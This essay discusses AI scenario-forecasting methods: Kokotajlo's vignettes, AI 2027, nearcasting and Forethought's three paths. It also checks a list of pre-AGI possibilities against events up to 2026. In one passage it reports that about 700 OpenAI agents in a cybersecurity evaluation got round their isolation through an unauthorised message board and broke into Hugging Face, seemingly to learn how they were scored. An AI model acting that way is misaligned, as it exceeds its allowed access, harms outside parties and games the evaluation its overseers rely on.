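Persuasion tools were one entry that Kokotajlo developed in depth. He also kept working on combining many changes into a single history. In June 2021 he and Katja Grace organised AI Impacts' two-day online Vignettes Workshop. Participants wrote vignettes, short and concrete future histories of AI and its effects. They then criticised the implausible parts of one another's drafts and revised their own.

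In the announcement, the organisers suggested that people who wanted help getting started could use a "random future generator". They didn't name the list, but they almost certainly meant the "Generate Future" button hosted by AI Impacts.

AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) collected some of the results. One of its aims was to fill out the range of plausible scenarios and so reduce bias in thinking about the future. But the writers chose their own scenarios, with "no particular systematic method for choosing an unbiased selection". Readers' comments could make each story more realistic, but they couldn't show which kinds of story were missing. They may even have narrowed the range of stories, because readers tend to object to the strangest events, even though real history contains plenty of them.

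The best-known vignette from the workshop is Kokotajlo's own, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He had meant to go on until the story reached some final outcome, such as utopia or extinction. He called it his median future, but claimed only that he knew of no similarly detailed history that was clearly more plausible, and he fully expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

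Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used much the same method to write *AI 2027*. They started in the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. In their scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that speed up its own AI research, while China tries to catch up.

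| | Random draws (2020) | *What 2026 looks like* (2021) | *AI 2027* (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Forward from the present | Forward from the present | Forward from the present |
| Length of a step | Five years | One year | A few months at first |
| What chooses the events | Chance, using the author's credences | The author's judgement | The authors' judgement |
| Effect of earlier events | The author revises the credences | The author assumes them when writing the next year | The authors assume them when writing the next period |
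| Result | A different future each time | One future | One future with two endings |

In the year-by-year scenarios, Kokotajlo still worked forward in time and revised later expectations in light of earlier events, but he dropped the button's random draws. This solved the button's problem with correlations, since an author who writes about hardware and public debate in the same year can make them fit together. It also left room for much more detail. However, the result was one path instead of a range of futures, and a planner can't use one path to estimate how often a plan would fail.

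Always choosing the most plausible next step can also produce an unlikely scenario. Suppose ten independent developments each have a 30% chance of happening in the next year. Each one will probably not happen, so an author who follows the rule strictly leaves out all ten. Yet on average three of them will happen, and the chance that none does is under 3%. Similarly, with all 47 entries at 0.2, the single most likely future is the one in which none of them happens, although it almost never comes up. The strict author would end up with AGI arriving in a world like the present, which is the assumption Kokotajlo wrote the list to correct.

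Kokotajlo didn't follow it that strictly. He admitted he had to make up many things to get the detail he wanted, and a year without surprises is implausible. But he now chose the surprises himself, so his sense of what fits the story could influence them again.

*AI 2027* has a similar weakness. Its authors wrote the first ending, in which the AI race continues, without aiming for a particular outcome. They then added a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome, so they partly chose that ending in advance. Restarting until a draft seems plausible also has the same drawback as redrawing random futures until one looks sensible.

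### How the 2021 scenario turned out

Kokotajlo reviewed his 2021 scenario with Clara Collier in the *Asterisk* interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). Collier called his predictions "frighteningly accurate", and those about the technology mostly were. He had written that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about running them for longer before they answered. He had also described "bureaucracies" of AI systems that call on one another and check one another's work, much like today's agent frameworks, and named 2026 as the year of the AI assistant. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots, and he thinks he slightly underestimated how widely people would use AI.

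Some of the details were wrong. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He thought developers would produce AI agents by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but they used mathematics, coding and web research problems. He also imagined assistants that would play video games with their users, and hadn't considered how much the visual processing would cost.

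His biggest error was his forecast of AI propaganda. In the story, AI-driven propaganda and censorship spread so far that liberals and conservatives use separate technology by 2026. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", although he was very uncertain about the size of the real effect, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results. He also argued that a company trying to sway voters would give its chatbot only a slight political tilt, which outsiders might not notice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla's experiment with a covert chatbot tested subtle influence fairly directly and found little effect.

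He explains the miss by saying that in 2021 many technology companies seemed to him to lean left and to moderate their platforms accordingly. He expected that trend to continue, along with a conservative backlash, but the companies largely stopped, and some switched sides. Assuming that one feature of 2021 politics would persist was a small version of the mistake the list was supposed to prevent. Several random draws might have included a future in which the trend reversed.

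Writing the scenario also led him to a question he hadn't thought to ask, and which the button couldn't have suggested because it draws only from the list. When he reached the years in which millions of people talk to chatbots, he realised that users would ask the chatbots whether they had feelings and what they wanted, and that companies would have to decide how the chatbots should answer. He predicted that companies would begin with flat denials and that market pressure would later favour more nuanced answers. He now considers this prediction partly right and thinks he probably put too much weight on the market.

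It's hard to know how much the method contributed to the scenario's correct predictions. Kokotajlo graded his own work, the scenario had no probabilities to score, and he says he was somewhat lucky to get the exact years right. The scenario is also famous partly because it came true, so a fair test would grade all the vignettes written for the same project, including those by other people.

### The objection from detail

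Every event an author adds to a scenario makes the whole scenario less likely, even if the event is likely given the earlier ones. If a scenario has twenty steps and each has a 90% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all twenty happen is about 12% (0.9²⁰).

Yet detail can make a story feel more likely. In one form of this effect, the conjunction fallacy, people judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. Similarly, in the fault-tree research, people thought a car was more likely to fail to start when they saw more of the causes written out. A scenario describes one path in detail and leaves the alternatives vague, so readers may give that path too much weight.

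Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims, and said that scenarios complement ordinary forecasting rather than replace it. He thinks working through each step can show an author that a possibility is more or less plausible than it seemed, and that concrete stories help people who are talking past each other in abstractions such as "fast takeoff" find out where they disagree.

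This is a good defence of writing scenarios, but it does less to protect readers, who see the finished story without the discarded drafts. Some will be sceptical anyway, and Collier said that parts of *AI 2027* had felt like science fiction. *AI 2027* also includes ordinary forecasts in its notes, such as AI agents scoring 65% on a test of basic computer tasks by mid-2025. Readers can check these without accepting the whole story.

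Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) wrote *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* for RAND, an American policy research organisation, with feedback from Kokotajlo and others. They advise planners to prepare for plausible, consequential and challenging scenarios without first agreeing on their probability, as military planners do for a conflict over Taiwan. This requires several scenarios that differ in important ways. The two endings of *AI 2027* start from roughly the same premises, so testing a policy against both won't show a planner how it would fare if AI progress stalled or a war cut off the supply of chips.

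## Planning for a changed world: arguments and events, 2022 to 2026

Preparing for several different futures takes time, so a planner has to decide how much effort to spend on the one that looks like the present. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued for starting with that one. He proposed answering strategic questions about transformative AI, meaning AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology, by assuming it arrives in a world otherwise fairly similar to today's. He called this method nearcasting, after election nowcasts, which estimate who would win if the vote took place today.

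Karnofsky deliberately adopted the assumption that Kokotajlo had found people making by default. He wanted to know which actions to fund, and found that many would help under one theory of the future but do harm under another. Holding the background fixed makes such questions easier to work on. In his nearcast, a fictional company called Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within about a year. It can delay deployment by 6 to 24 months for safety without a competitor deploying something less safe first. Karnofsky could then ask what Magma should do with that time.

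He gave several reasons for working this way. A future close to the present is easier to picture in detail, and once planners have an answer for it, they can ask which expected changes would alter that answer. Repeating the exercise every few years would show how the recommendations shift as the world changes, providing weak feedback in a field that has little feedback of any kind. He also argued that the worlds most like today's are those where transformative AI arrives soon, and that planning ahead is most useful for those worlds because people in them will have the least time to react.

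Calculations with Kokotajlo's button support the idea that the world would be more familiar if AGI arrived early. Suppose a user gives each of the 47 entries a 0.2 chance of happening over twenty years, at a steady rate. Each entry then has about a 2.2% chance of happening within two years. The chance that none of them happens is 35% over two years and 1 in 36,000 over twenty. Karnofsky's argument does not require early arrival to be likely. If its probability is one in four, and work done now is three times as useful in that case, early arrival accounts for half of the work's expected value.

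Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later on. He also noted that a nearly unchanged world with transformative AI a year away implies a very fast transition, and he thought reality would probably differ from his scenario in this respect. Nearcasting seems a sensible place to start if the planner keeps redoing it. Someone who nearcasts once and then follows the plan for ten years is again assuming that the world won't change before transformative AI arrives.

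### Three orders of events

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, came close to the opposite conclusion in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025). It argues that AI will probably change a good deal before the largest challenges arrive. In its view, these early changes will affect which later actions work, because they will alter who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have. It illustrates this with three hypothetical paths.

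On the first path, a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough lets AI systems improve AI very rapidly. AGI arrives while the main decision-making institutions are much as they are now. Forethought thinks that preparing to automate safety research would be especially important here, and that preparing a coordinated slowdown might be worth trying. Most other problems could wait until superintelligent AI can help.

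In a turbocharged economy, AI systems take on larger and larger tasks and drive growth across many sectors. Some people become extremely rich while many others lose their jobs. Research speeds up everywhere but still needs humans, and the intelligence explosion comes later. By then AI is a much bigger political issue, governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and different groups may be in power. The priorities include developing technical and legal frameworks for AI agents of roughly human ability, maintaining a balance of power, and keeping liberal governments relevant and legitimate.

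In the third path, epistemics first, AI becomes part of the infrastructure people use to find information, make decisions and coordinate, and it increasingly determines what they see and trust. If this goes well, decision-makers understand their situation better than anyone can today, and very large-scale coordination may become feasible. People should then lay the groundwork for ambitious joint plans and put less into plans that depend on today's ways of reaching decisions. They should also find ways to measure which tools deserve trust, because the same infrastructure could mislead people.

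On the silent path, the small institute that planned to spend fifteen years building relationships with civil servants and AI companies would find its contacts still in their jobs, but they might have very little time to act. In a turbocharged economy, the institute might have to start again with new officials and new firms. If epistemics changed first, the quality of the AI tools that officials consult might matter more than who had earned their trust.

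### The case for the silent path

Someone could accept all this and still concentrate on the silent path. Forethought gives two reasons. Progress towards AGI may be too fast or too sudden for other technologies to develop and spread first. And people working today may have more leverage on that path, because few others would be paying attention, the stakes would be extremely high, and the background would be fairly predictable.

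Forethought doesn't find either reason very compelling. On speed, it replies that current AI systems already seem close to the kinds that could transform other parts of life, and that technology rarely advances in large jumps, so systems short of AGI should be capable enough to change a lot. Adoption takes time but can be quick once a product is good enough. On leverage, it accepts that each person's work on the silent path counts for more because few others do it, but it sees extra leverage elsewhere too, and doubts that people are in practice well placed to help in silent scenarios.

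Forethought and Karnofsky agree that a world like today's is easier to visualise. Karnofsky counted this as an advantage, because it lets people think through one crucial period concretely. Forethought suspects that it's why the silent path gets too much attention. Both can be right, because ease of imagination is a good reason to work through a scenario first but isn't evidence that the scenario is probable. The fault-tree experiment suggests that people confuse ease of imagination with probability.

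Another Forethought argument, about leverage, doesn't depend on the silent path being unlikely. Only people alive before the first transformation can work on it, while people alive afterwards can still work on the later ones. Work on the later ones may also matter little beside the large amount of AI labour directed at the same questions, and nearer events are easier to predict. Forethought adds that early changes may be smaller than later ones, and that some late problems need preparation now.

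### Changing the order

Kokotajlo's list has no order, so his five-year procedure produces one by chance, and the user plans around whatever comes up. Forethought treats the order as something people might influence. It thinks the silent path is unusually dangerous because humanity would meet superintelligent AI without the tools that earlier changes could have supplied. If that path is likely but not certain, people could try to avoid it by speeding up other applications of AI, such as tools for coordination. They could choose which technologies to invest in, or help some spread faster.

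A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a problem with putting epistemics first. A government with authoritarian tendencies might get the best tools before anyone else and use the strategic insight to hold power permanently, perhaps without the public ever learning that the tools exist. Lizka, one of the article's three authors, agreed that who gets the tools matters as well as how they are designed. Another reply pointed out that checking whether a proposal concentrates power often takes less work than devising one that does, which favours defenders when proposals are mostly visible. That advantage mostly disappears if a government keeps its use of the tools secret, as the reader feared.

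Besides knowing which changes could happen, a planner who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive has to predict who will get each one first and be right about which order is safer. Forethought is more confident that the order matters than that any particular order is safer.

### Similar questions, few citations

Forethought's article begins with 18 possible early effects of AI under five headings, and several closely match entries in Kokotajlo's list: an energy glut, mass unemployment, personalised misinformation and brain emulation. The main text mentions neither Kokotajlo nor his list. Both documents thank Max Daniel for comments on drafts, so the idea could have reached Forethought through him, but a shared reader is very weak evidence of influence.

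Clarke and Whittlestone's *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) collects possible effects from the literature and groups them into five areas: scientific progress, cooperation and conflict, power and inequality, epistemic processes, and the values that steer humanity's future. It cites two pieces by Kokotajlo, his essay on persuasion tools and a post about the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors as precedents for a sudden takeover, but it doesn't cite "Relevant pre-AGI possibilities". Kokotajlo's documented influence on the survey therefore came through his other work.

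Clarke and Whittlestone wanted to know which effects of AI, good or bad, might last into the far future, whereas Kokotajlo was looking for changes that might upset a plan before AGI arrives. Both cover warning shots. A planner can use Kokotajlo's entry to consider what happens if one occurs. Clarke and Whittlestone ask whether to expect any, and which governance tools could avert catastrophe if alignment is very difficult and no warning comes. Anyone whose plan relies on a warning shot to create political will also needs to answer Clarke and Whittlestone's questions.

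### Eight entries and what happened

By December 2026, the list could be compared with more than six years of events. The table below draws its information about Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from a securities filing that Infobae described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), and the company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Scott Aaronson wrote about the mathematical result in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published the productivity figure the same month. The account of the warning shot comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator of AI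 systems.

| Entry | Evidence up to December 2026 | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| 11. Theorem provers | An AI system proved a long-open conjecture in quantum computing, and a proof-checking program certified the result (Aaronson) | Yes |
| 12. Narrow AI for natural language processing | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae) | Yes, though the AI is hardly narrow |
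| 25. Change in investment in AGI | Anthropic alone disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments (Fortune) | Yes |
| 26. New social movements or ideological shifts | Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to pace frontier AI (Anthropic) | Partly |
| 28. AI alignment warning shot | About 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on another company (METR) | Yes, by Kokotajlo's definition |
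| 36. Automation of human labour | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 (Anthropic), but US output per hour rose only 2.1% in a year (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Inside AI companies, not yet across the economy |
| 29. Brain scanning | Nobody has scanned a whole human brain in the detail that emulation would need | No |
| 47. Formation of a world government | National governments still make AI policy separately | No |

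The warning shot took place in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two investigators from METR and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 700 of them coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board. They seem to have done it mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

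The break-in is a good example of what Kokotajlo's entry describes, a convincing real-world alignment failure. It fits less well with Clarke and Whittlestone's definition of warning shots as small-scale catastrophes that could galvanise more work on alignment, because a break-in at one company is arguably not a catastrophe of any size.

Kokotajlo included theorem provers because they might help with alignment research that involves proofs. A proof about quantum computers shows that the technology exists, but it isn't evidence that anyone has used it to make AI safer. Since he asked users for the chance that each entry would occur "in a strategically relevant way", a strict reader could consider this entry unresolved.

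Claude's share of Anthropic's research and development rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% about six months later, by the company's own estimate, which relied on ratings by its own models. Over roughly the same period, US productivity growth stayed at the low end of its range for the past two years. AI seems to be changing AI research faster than it is changing the rest of the economy. This gives some support to the belief that AGI will arrive before other transformations have spread. Forethought's point about sudden jumps doesn't address this evidence, because a steady rise in one sector can still be faster than the spread of AI through the others. But the public has been able to see signs of the change. Agents have attacked a well-known company, and the head of a leading developer is publicly asking for a slower pace. None of Forethought's three paths has research accelerating first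 and in full public view.

### Why the table gives no score

Kokotajlo never predicted that the entries would happen, and the probabilities he set in advance were hasty guesses with "ambiguous" criteria, so it would be a mistake to report that he got five or six out of eight.

The ambiguity has a large effect on forecasting scores. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. A user who gave the warning shot a probability of 0.3 in 2020 would score 0.49 if the Hugging Face break-in counts and 0.09 if it doesn't, so the choice of definition affects the score more than the forecaster's skill does.

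The two noes aren't misses either, because the deadline for every entry is the arrival of advanced AGI, and brain scanning could still come first. A broad list will always contain hits. The investment entry, for example, covers both a rush towards AGI and a rush away from it, so almost any large change in investment satisfies it. The tally also depends on which eight entries are chosen, and adding autonomous weapons or a large war would be as defensible as adding nanotechnology or in vitro brains.

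The table can show whether someone who checked a plan against the list in 2020 would have considered things that later mattered. They clearly would have considered the warning shot and the surge in investment.

### The entry that Kokotajlo never added

The reader who noticed in 2020 that the list had no entry for progress in algorithms also explained why it should have one. AI systems of the time needed enormous amounts of computation and data, and researchers had no good theory of why they worked, so better methods might cut both requirements by several orders of magnitude. The reader added that in many other areas of computing, better algorithms had often brought larger gains than faster hardware.

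Kokotajlo replied that he had considered something like "new insights accelerate AI development" but had left it out because it seemed too closely tied to AI timelines. He then agreed that it belonged on the list. He revised the page after publication, adding a sentence about education based on a source he consulted on 9 July 2020. But in July 2026 the list still had 47 entries, and none was about algorithms.

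His original reason was not strong. He had tagged 31 of the entries as relevant to timelines, including faster hardware and hardware stagnation, so a close tie to timelines didn't usually disqualify an entry. Some existing entries come near the subject. Automated research tools could produce better algorithms, and a better algorithm could create a hardware overhang by suddenly making existing chips sufficient. Neither entry would lead a planner to ask what happens if the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling year after year.

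That appears to be what happened. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, though he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Kaplan knows his own company's models best, but an outside estimate supports his claim. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Over three years that compounds to a factor of 216, compared with 2.8 under Moore's Law.

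The omission matters most for plans that use computing power to decide which AI systems to regulate. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a Californian law, it treated 10²⁶ training operations as a starting point for regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish has since said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that relying on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ instead. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months, so the lower threshold would soon need replacing too.

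Algorithmic progress depends partly on hardware, however, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026), and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that this extra computing power explains much of the speed-up. In one model he uses, the rate of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone then raises the rate by 46%, while doubling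 both inputs doubles it. On this view, rules that limit the computing power companies use for research could slow algorithmic progress, even if the resulting models fell below a threshold on the size of a single training run.
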